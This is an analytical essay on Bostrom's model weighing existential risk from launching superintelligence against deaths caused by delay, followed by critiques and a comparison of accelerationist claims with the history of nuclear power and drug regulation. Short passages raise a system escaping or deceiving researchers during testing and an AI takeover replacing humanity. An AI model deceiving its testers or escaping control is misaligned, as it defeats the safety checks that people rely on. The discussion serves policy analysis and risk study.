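Jones's results suggest that people might accept much more danger from an AI that also lengthened their lives. Bostrom has used that benefit to argue for speed, although his earlier work on delay put safety first. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the stars. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people. Humanity would then lose roughly 10^14 potential lives for every second of delay, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

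Even given those numbers, extinction would be a far greater loss than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being regardless of who enjoys it, should prioritize making technological development safer over making it faster.

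He also noted that the answer changes on a *person-affecting view*, which counts benefits and harms to existing people but not the value of creating new ones. Someone with this view has reason to hope that better medicine arrives in time for people alive today, but not to regret that trillions of possible people will never be born. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), as in his 2002 paper, he favoured building superintelligence soon, though with great care.

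More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out the person-affecting case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing AI to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves enormously.

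### The 97% gamble

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, it could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence also carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

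(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1400, or 97%.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67% with 20 extra years and 98.6% with a 1,400-year life.

Few people would take a 3% chance of a very long life over a near certainty of an ordinary one. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Many people also care less about the distant future than about the next few years. If they discount each future year by 3%, a 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18 years of present life and a 1,400-year one about 33. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%, or to 72% if life also becomes twice as good. Most of the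 97% therefore comes from valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year.

### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year, but some people die while they wait. Let p be the present risk and k the rate at which it falls. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

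1400·k·p > (1400/40)·(1 − p) − 1

The left side is the gain from a safer launch. The right side is what people lose by dying before the launch, minus the time they live through while waiting.

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the two sides balance at a risk of 19%. Starting from 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach that level. If research cuts the risk by half every year, people should wait until it is about 3%, which takes 3.9 years. If research cuts it by 1% a year, they should launch immediately at 50%, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

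The table shows how Bostrom's other assumptions change the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column gives the risk that remains at launch if the initial risk is 50%.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
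| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life becomes twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Extra life adds less value the more people have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the reward of a 1,400-year life, while a better quality of life favours an earlier launch. People are more cautious if each extra year of life adds less value than the last, just as the falling value of extra consumption makes them more cautious in Jones's model. These changes move the date by a few years, but in every row the launch still carries at least a 15% chance of killing everyone.

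The best delay depends much more on the assumptions when safety research is slower. If research cuts a 50% risk by 1% a year, the best delay is zero in the first and third rows, 29 years in the second and 4.4 years in the last.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the cost of short delays. To give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes that 2.5% of them die each year. The actual rate, based on 170,000 deaths a day, is less than 0.8% a year, because most people's risk of dying is low now and rises later. For people now alive, the rate will reach roughly 0.9% in ten years. At 0.9%, the break-even risk in the first row falls from 19% to about 7%. If the risk started at 20%, people would then wait almost ten years instead of eight months.

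Different people would also prefer different dates. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects from superintelligence, so for now that person wouldn't expect to live longer because of an early launch. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would want to launch at a risk of about 36%, given the same 10% progress in safety. Bostrom adds that poor, sick and unhappy people have less to lose, so he thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier date.

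He considers the view that people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from living longer, which would favour the young instead. He suspects people believe this because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would trade at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Fast to capability, then a short pause

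Bostrom sums up his practical suggestion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the later models of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he separates the time spent developing a system capable of superintelligence from any pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

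In one example, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. The first 1.3 years nearly halve the risk, and the next five remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

Suppose that such a system would normally take ten years to develop, and that safety research would cut the risk by 5% a year during that time. If developers could build it immediately, Bostrom's model favours doing so and then pausing for 1.3 years, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. With a starting risk of 50%, this means launching ten years sooner but raises the chance that everyone dies from 16% to 26%.

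One commenter compared hurrying towards the final pause to speeding towards a cliff and braking at the last second. The benefit of the pause and the argument for hurrying both depend on how much faster safety research would go with a finished system, which nobody has measured. The model also puts most of the danger from AI at the moment of launch. If the system could escape or deceive researchers during testing, these figures would understate the risk of reaching that stage sooner.

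Bostrom also models a policy of launching a system early if it keeps passing safety tests and waiting if it keeps failing them. In his examples, this policy changes the average risk at launch by less than four percentage points in either direction, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The policy works only if the people in charge would actually postpone a launch after a failed test.

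A badly designed pause can do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies and countries, or into secret military programmes if the rules exempt national security. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. A resulting recession could encourage the zero-sum politics that Friedman fears, and strict enforcement could give governments dangerous powers. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent because each new group of decision-makers finds its own reasons to wait.

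One commenter replied that many of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also cover chips and algorithms. That is true, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure they will get a successful one. Bostrom grants that a campaign might do some good even if it failed, for example by attracting money to safety research.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to test its system for longer. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, while the pause in his example is 1.3 years. A pause that long would probably require an agreement between developers or governments.

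### A deal that kills 97% of people

Bostrom notes that in his model, as in Jones's, x could equally be the expected share of people who die. A commenter used this to imagine a second deal, in which superintelligence certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in Bostrom's gamble, but almost everyone would find the deal monstrous. The commenter thought the gamble was even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

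Bostrom replied that he didn't intend the first model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although he had headed the table of its limits "Acceptable AI-risk". He meant it to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that, and he introduced the later models because the first leaves out so much. He added that killing part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected result is the same. Some people would also object to the unequal outcome of the second deal.

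The commenter pointed out that the same problem arises in the more realistic models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model for length of life is when the risk reaches 32%, and killing 32% of people to extend the lives of the rest would still be horrifying. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress only partly answers this objection, because launching a system with a known 32% chance of killing everyone is a deliberate act, and most of the people it endangers have had no say.

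### People who don't exist yet

Other commenters objected that a calculation ignoring future generations is a poor guide to public policy. They said earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify staking humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his complete ethical position but may be part of a plausible one, so he wanted to find out what it implies. He also argued that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, and that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe.

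Even a little concern for future people can justify a much longer delay. Another commenter repeated Bostrom's calculation for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 6%.

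Bostrom left the impersonal side of the question for later work, but his method allows a rough comparison. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until superintelligence removes them. With the same starting risk and the same progress in safety, this person would wait about 29 years, until the risk from superintelligence fell below 1%. Whether to delay for months or decades can therefore depend more on whose lives count than on any disagreement about AI.

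The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to how Bostrom presents the argument as well as to its assumptions. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the policy if challenged, while politicians and AI executives could still use the paper to justify rushing ahead. Bostrom does write that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, but he also offers a slogan about how fast to go, which readers may well remember better than the qualifications.

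Häggström also thinks Bostrom misjudges what existing people want. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, and suggests that young people's wish to save their grandparents roughly cancels out old people's wish to protect their grandchildren. But many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and the model leaves out that wish. A version of the person-affecting view that respected people's goals, and not only the length and quality of their lives, would give that wish some weight.

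Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a failed superintelligence would also kill people who had refused to take the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that working out the harms and benefits is useful whoever makes the final decision. That answers the charge that he wants a planner to choose for everyone, but it doesn't establish who would have the right to approve the risk.

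### Who would live for 1,400 years

Bostrom said in the comments that he had chosen 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the argument. The exact number matters less with a 3% discount rate, because even an endless life is then worth only slightly more than one of 1,400 years. Similarly, if the new medicine took 20 years after the launch to reach anyone, the limit in the simplest model would fall only from 97% to 95%.

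The argument depends much more on whether superintelligence would extend life that far at all, and for whom. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be about 1 in 80,000. If one person in ten got them, the highest risk worth taking would be 77%, even though the other nine would face the danger with nothing to gain. Bostrom set aside most questions about how people would share the benefits.

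Bostrom also sets aside outcomes worse than death. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting such an outcome would lower the risk worth taking, perhaps by a lot, because people could lose more than their remaining 40 years of life.

Medical progress without superintelligence might also extend lives. Bostrom works out what would happen if, by the time a capable system existed, such progress had lowered death rates to the same level that superintelligence would. With a low discount rate and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause in the earlier example grows from about 6 years to 34. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and critics thought he should have included it in the main comparison.

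Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be good reasons to wait longer. He doubted they would come soon, because anti-ageing research has been slow and very few people have signed up to be frozen. He thought AI might speed up longevity research before becoming superintelligent, which he considered another reason for any pause to come late.

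### Does the case for delay depend on favouring humans?

Some supporters of faster AI argue that the usual case for delay isn't really utilitarian, because putting human survival first favours one species. The argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies well to an asteroid impact, because an asteroid that killed all complex life could leave the universe empty. But an AI that replaced humanity might go on to build its own civilisation, perhaps with vast numbers of conscious beings, and in their view a strict utilitarian shouldn't care whether those beings are human. The people AI killed would still suffer a terrible loss, but existing people would also die because of delay.

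One objection is that AIs may not be conscious, or may fill the universe with things of no value. Supporters of the argument reply that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one. Critics think there are some grounds for a guess, because future humans will inherit genes and culture from people alive today, and so will probably share more of their values than an AI that took power by force would.

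Uncertainty on this point doesn't remove the utilitarian case for delay. Suppose a future run by AIs would, on average, be worth 99% as much as one run by humans. Preventing a takeover would then save 1% of the future's value, and by Bostrom's arithmetic a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of takeover would still justify a delay of about 100,000 years. The case disappears only if an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as good as a human one, or better.

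If creating happy lives is good in itself, that could favour letting AI replace humanity, provided a world of AIs would be better. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. A person-affecting view rules out that trade, because on that view creating the AIs adds no value and the death of everyone alive is an enormous loss.

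People can also value humanity's survival without being utilitarians. Most don't decide what to protect by adding up well-being across the universe, and they may feel obligations to their ancestors and descendants that they don't feel towards an AI. The case for delay rests on such commitments, which is no objection to it in their view. But its supporters therefore can't always claim to be impartial, particularly when delay leads to deaths.

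About 68 million people a year are likely to die over the next decade. If advanced AI could have prevented all those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 680 million more deaths, equal to about 8% of the world's population. If we count only existing people and treat every death as equally bad, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than eight percentage points to be worthwhile. No delay could do that if the risk were only 2% to begin with. If the risk were 20% and safety research cut the remaining risk by 10% each year, ten years would bring it down to 7%, and the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused.

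## The accelerationist argument and the record of nuclear power and medicines

Bostrom weighs the deaths that a delay would cause against the danger it might avert. The most prominent public case for speed has come from investors and engineers who talk mainly about the deaths from delay. *Accelerationists*, who argue that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible, say that caution has led to deaths before. Their usual examples are nuclear power and new medicines, and researchers have studied both closely enough to check the claim.

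### Thiel on stagnation and world government

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, made an early version of the case in his 2011 National Review essay *The End of the Future*. Travel had been getting faster for centuries, from sailing ships to jets, but airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. Adjusted for inflation, oil cost more than it had during the 1979–80 crisis. Nuclear power was supposed to provide electricity "too cheap to meter", but in his view environmentalists and fears about the spread of nuclear weapons had defeated it.

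As a rough measure of the slowdown, Thiel told The Harvard Salient in 2026 that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average scientist achieves 99% less. This resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding on research productivity, but they think ideas are getting harder to find. Thiel finds that explanation self-serving and blames a culture that became afraid of risk, and the regulators that came with it. He told the Hoover Institution (2024) that people would still be playing Pong if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had controlled video games as it controls medicines. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because research on computer chips also became less productive, and no agency has to approve a new chip.

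Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, takes the slowdown since the early 1970s seriously but ridicules Thiel's account of it. Thiel says the hippies won in 1969, when Woodstock followed the moon landing by three weeks. Heer replies that Nixon, Reagan and Thatcher won, and that decades of deregulation and tax cuts didn't restore growth. That counts against deregulation as politicians carried it out, though they deregulated airlines and banks much more than reactors or medicines.

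Thiel told the New York Times in June 2025 that people should keep trying AI because the alternative was "total stagnation". His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. He compares AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s, and the internet's boost to productivity was brief. American income per person has grown by more than 1% a year this century. Losing a similar boost from AI would be disappointing, but growth would continue.

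Thiel also makes a separate political argument. He accepts that nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI weapons could destroy the world, and he thinks that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI, are winning Silicon Valley's debate on the subject. But he believes that their implicit solution is a world state strong enough to control every dangerous technology, and that nobody could reverse a totalitarian world state. Borrowing from the Bible, he calls the destruction of the world Armageddon and the totalitarian state the Antichrist, and he wants a narrow path between them. According to the forum post *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel thinks the Antichrist would promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and he sees AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation.

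A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition too, so Thiel has identified a real danger of strict controls. His weakest assumption is that controls need a world state. Governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under a 1987 treaty, and international inspectors have monitored civilian reactors for decades, all without a world government. Both arrangements work partly because chemical factories and reactors are large and few. If people could train a dangerous AI on a handful of chips, enforcing a ban would take surveillance much closer to what Thiel fears.

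Thiel also makes one of his opponents' best arguments, that a world with faster technological progress might have destroyed itself by now. Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided war in 1962, but he doubts they would have done so every time. He suspects that people slowed technology down because they sensed it had become a trap.

Thiel has money at stake. The Harvard Salient describes him as an early investor in OpenAI, and Palantir sells AI software to governments. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. He adds that if AI safety researchers are the Antichrist's unwitting soldiers, nobody can discuss AI regulation in good faith. Lichtenberg attributes this theory partly to *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things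 in July 2026, but the essay is about Catholic theology and mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers. Self-interest also doesn't explain Thiel's whole record. According to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, he was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which works on the dangers of AI.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen makes a broader empirical claim than Thiel. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, and that AI could prevent common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder". Politically, he argues that central planners can never know enough to run an economy, because the relevant information is scattered among buyers and sellers. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among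 the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society.

If a preventable death from delay is murder, as the manifesto claims, so is a preventable death from a reckless launch, and the manifesto gives no estimate of either. The argument about scattered information is also incomplete, because prices reflect what buyers and sellers know and care about, and someone who breathes the smoke from a power station may be neither. The case for nuclear power itself depends on counting deaths that the price of coal leaves out.

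Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, so readers may suspect that his argument serves his own interests. A possible answer is his claim in the manifesto, citing the economist William Nordhaus, that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions and everyone else gets the rest, so the public benefits from new technology much more than the companies that develop it. But Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies will move too fast if they also bear only a small share of the harm.

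The manifesto drew quick replies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) treats most of it as a familiar statement of faith in technology, but says it goes too far near the end. Meyer's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023) disputes Andreessen's description of techno-optimism as a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* makes the most damaging objection, that Andreessen is fighting a strawman because most reasonable people already like technology. Someone can want to slow one kind of AI and still want faster progress almost everywhere else. Yudkowsky, for example, had wanted a national network of robotic electric cars.

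### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started as an online movement. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos. This was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and who founded the AI hardware company Extropic the same year.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon starts from a theory in physics that when energy flows through matter, the matter may tend to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. He treats life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples, and concludes that the universe favours civilisations that use ever more energy. He thinks people should follow this "will of the universe", even if machines eventually replace biological life. His political argument, which resembles Andreessen's, is that an economy is too chaotic for officials to steer, so free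 experiment and competition will work better than control.

Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this inference the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good because it happens in nature. A wildfire dissipates a forest's energy very quickly, but that is no reason to start one. A reader of Verdon's notes imagines a doctor who won't treat a patient's cancer because her nutrients are meant to return to the universe.

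Verdon also argues from evolution. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness, and infers that regulators should allow as much variety as possible. This works when one member's failure doesn't bring down the others. If 1,000 companies each take a gamble with a 10% chance of ruin, about 900 survive and others can copy the winners. But humanity is a single population. If it takes ten gambles that each carry a 10% chance of extinction, it has about a 65% chance of dying out, which would leave no survivors for natural selection to act on.

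Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. This seems about right for e/acc, since its policy advice would be much the same without its appeals to physics.

### The reactors missing after Chernobyl

Andreessen blames the *precautionary principle*, roughly the rule that people should guard against serious harm before they have full proof of it. He says it would have blocked nearly all progress since fire and that its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power, though legal historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. But his main complaint, that fear of nuclear power did great harm, is a quantitative claim.

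The largest estimate comes from the economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang. They extended the growth trend in nuclear plants from before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and compared it with what happened. They then estimated how much cleaner the air would have been with the missing plants, and used the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index to convert that into years of life. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they concluded that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer plants worldwide over 38 years, with almost all of the missing plants in democracies. They estimated that each plant would have saved more than 800,000 years of life, and that democracies lost over 318 million years of life in total, including 141 million in the United States.

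Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, adds that delays in building new reactors kept older, less safe ones running. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) summarises the political explanation that fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the accident to lobby against new reactors.

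The figure for the United States is probably too high, because American nuclear construction was already in trouble. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose and many projects ran far over budget. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered none for about thirty years. Reactors ordered earlier were still opening in the 1980s, which made the trend look better than it was. The title of Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also disputes the accident's role.

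Even a large error in the economists' estimate might not change the overall conclusion. If each person killed by air pollution loses ten years of life, 318 million lost years correspond to about 32 million deaths. Most estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to several tens of thousands. If the economists' estimate were a hundred times too high, the lack of those reactors would still have caused more deaths than the accident.

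Thiel explains the decline differently. In 1974, India tested a nuclear bomb using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. He thinks the United States then created its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officially for safety but really to stop the spread of weapons, and that the commission has approved basically no reactor designs in almost fifty years. The commission has certified several designs since 1997, including a small modular reactor and a design that now runs in Georgia. Congress set it up mainly because a single agency had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

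But Thiel is right that the pollution estimates leave out weapons. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 500 million people with 40 years left each, a loss of 20 billion years of life. Then 389 extra plants would have done more harm than good if they had raised the chance of such a war by more than 1.6 percentage points. That seems unlikely for plants in democracies, since most of those countries either had nuclear weapons already or had promised not to build them. The risk would be a serious objection to plants in countries that might want a bomb.

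### Germany's phase-out

Germany offers better evidence because researchers can observe the power stations that replaced its reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government immediately shut almost half of its country's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records and machine learning to predict how each power station would have run without the closures. They then estimated the deaths from the extra pollution. The table shows their 2017 figures as Winters reports them in *The Unintended Consequences*, with electricity in terawatt-hours.

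| | Actual | Without the phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86 | 139 |
| Hard coal | 118 | 90 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160 | 154 |
| Gas | 40 | 32 |
| Renewables and other | 176 | 176 |
| Net exports | 17 | 27 |
| Deaths from air pollution per year | 8,550 | 7,407 |

Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,140 extra deaths a year, four-fifths of them from hard coal. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, with deaths making up over 70%. The published version lowered this estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but still concluded that the benefits could exceed the costs only if policymakers greatly overestimated the danger of an accident.

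A rough calculation supports them. The Fukushima accident cost Japan about €170 billion. To justify costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have had to prevent an accident of that size every 20 to 60 years. The world has had two such accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the nine reactors that Germany had closed by 2017 would have had one about every 1,100 years.

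The calculation assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of renewable power with or without the phase-out. Supporters of the phase-out can reply that the campaign against nuclear power also built the political support for wind and solar. Most of the harm came from the order of closures. Germany could have avoided many of these deaths by closing its coal stations before its nuclear ones.

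The German results also cast doubt on the size of the Chernobyl estimate. They imply about 21 deaths for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, or 170 a year for a typical large reactor. Over 38 years, that is 6,500 deaths. At ten years of life lost per death, the total is 65,000 years, about a twelfth of what Makarin and colleagues attribute to each plant. Some of the gap is reasonable, because many plants have several reactors and coal smoke was dirtier in the 1980s. The German figure still looks more reliable, because it is based on recorded output rather than a trend projected over decades.

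### Medicines since 1962

Until 1962, an American company that had shown a new drug was safe could start selling it after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs worked, normally in controlled trials, and to wait for approval. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from over 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. The public avoided some useless drugs but lost useful ones too, and he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

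The law wasn't the only cause of the decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, where companies didn't yet have to prove effectiveness. In 1978 the economist Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which leaves a factor of about two that could be attributed to American regulation.

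Claims about lives lost to FDA delays often concern beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached Europe years before the United States. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol badly damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, for heart attack survivors and predicted that it would save thousands of lives a year. Critics asked how many people had died during the wait. But the Norwegian trial that proved the benefit had appeared only that April, so for most of the wait nobody knew how well timolol worked.

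The case for strict review usually begins with thalidomide. A West German company sold it as a sedative from 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data and never approved it, and doctors there found fewer than 20 cases. West Germany had about 5,000 cases from a quarter as many births. At that rate, normal sales in the United States might have harmed around 20,000 babies. But Kelsey stopped the drug under the safety law already in force, so thalidomide isn't evidence that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness did more good than harm.

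Two other heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, are better evidence for that requirement. Doctors gave them to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. In a trial that reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, because heart patients often die anyway.

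This is a problem for Thiel's proposal, which he described to The Harvard Salient, that the FDA drop double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the real drug, and let people use any drug that is safe. The agency had already judged encainide and flecainide safe enough to sell for other heart conditions. Thiel has also invested in psychedelic drug companies, partly because blind trials of psychedelics can't work properly when patients can tell whether they have taken the drug.

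Drug approval doesn't catch every danger. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it. A team led by David Graham of the FDA estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The most direct evidence on speed comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Review times fell sharply. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest harm, the net gain was 84,000 years. So the FDA had been too slow, as the accelerationists say, but hiring more reviewers solved much of the problem without weakening the standards of evidence.

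The best standard also varies with the disease. The economist Andrew Lo and colleagues calculated that for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, regulators should accept a more than 20% chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual limit of 2.5%. A dying patient loses little by trying something that fails. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient relies on the same idea.

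### From reactors and drugs to AI

The record of nuclear power and medicines supports the accelerationist argument that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. People blame officials for a reactor accident or a harmful drug, but hardly ever for deaths from coal smoke or deaths among patients waiting for a treatment. Regulators could become too cautious for the same reason about AI that diagnoses illness or drives cars, where mistakes would harm a limited number of people and developers could correct them.

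After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, and after thalidomide, governments changed how companies test drugs. But nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

Extinction would also be a far larger loss. If the world's 8.2 billion people have 40 years left each on average, it would take away about 330 billion years of life. The Chernobyl study's estimate of 318 million years lost to the nuclear slowdown, which is probably too high, is about a thousandth of that. Slowing AI could do as much harm as that estimate and still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Accelerationists can answer that AI might save far more lives than nuclear power, as in Bostrom's model, in which case slowing it would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile.

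Accelerationists can also answer that people have always predicted disaster from new technology. Andreessen complains that myths "like Frankenstein, Oppenheimer, and Terminator" haunt people's nightmares. He names Pessimists Archive, an account that collects old fears about inventions, among his "patron saints". Repeated false alarms are a good reason to doubt the next one. But suppose people had wrongly predicted that each of 20 technologies would end the world. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate from such a record, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases. The next prediction would then have a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5%, which is still far too high to ignore.

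The record is also misleading because no one would be left to look back on a correct prediction of extinction. Most of the old alarms, though, weren't about extinction. Physicists on the Manhattan Project did ask whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they worked through the calculation before testing a bomb. Thiel's doubts about 1962 suggest that fear of nuclear weapons is not a false alarm.

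A more worrying lesson from nuclear power is that excessive caution can last for decades. For more than thirty years, the United States did not start building any reactor that it went on to finish. Biologists handled a pause much better. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the halt with safety rules, which the American government relaxed over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 bacteria with a human gene were producing insulin for patients. The biologists had planned the meeting when they called for the halt, whereas nobody had set a date for reconsidering the slowdown in nuclear power.

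## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

In 2026 forecasters and the heads of leading AI companies proposed ways to slow *frontier AI*, the most capable models at the time. Some critics replied that a slowdown would reduce the world's growth, perhaps permanently. The proposals range from a six-week delay at one company to a ten-year delay under an agreement between governments, so the amount of growth that could be lost varies enormously.

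### From six weeks to ten years

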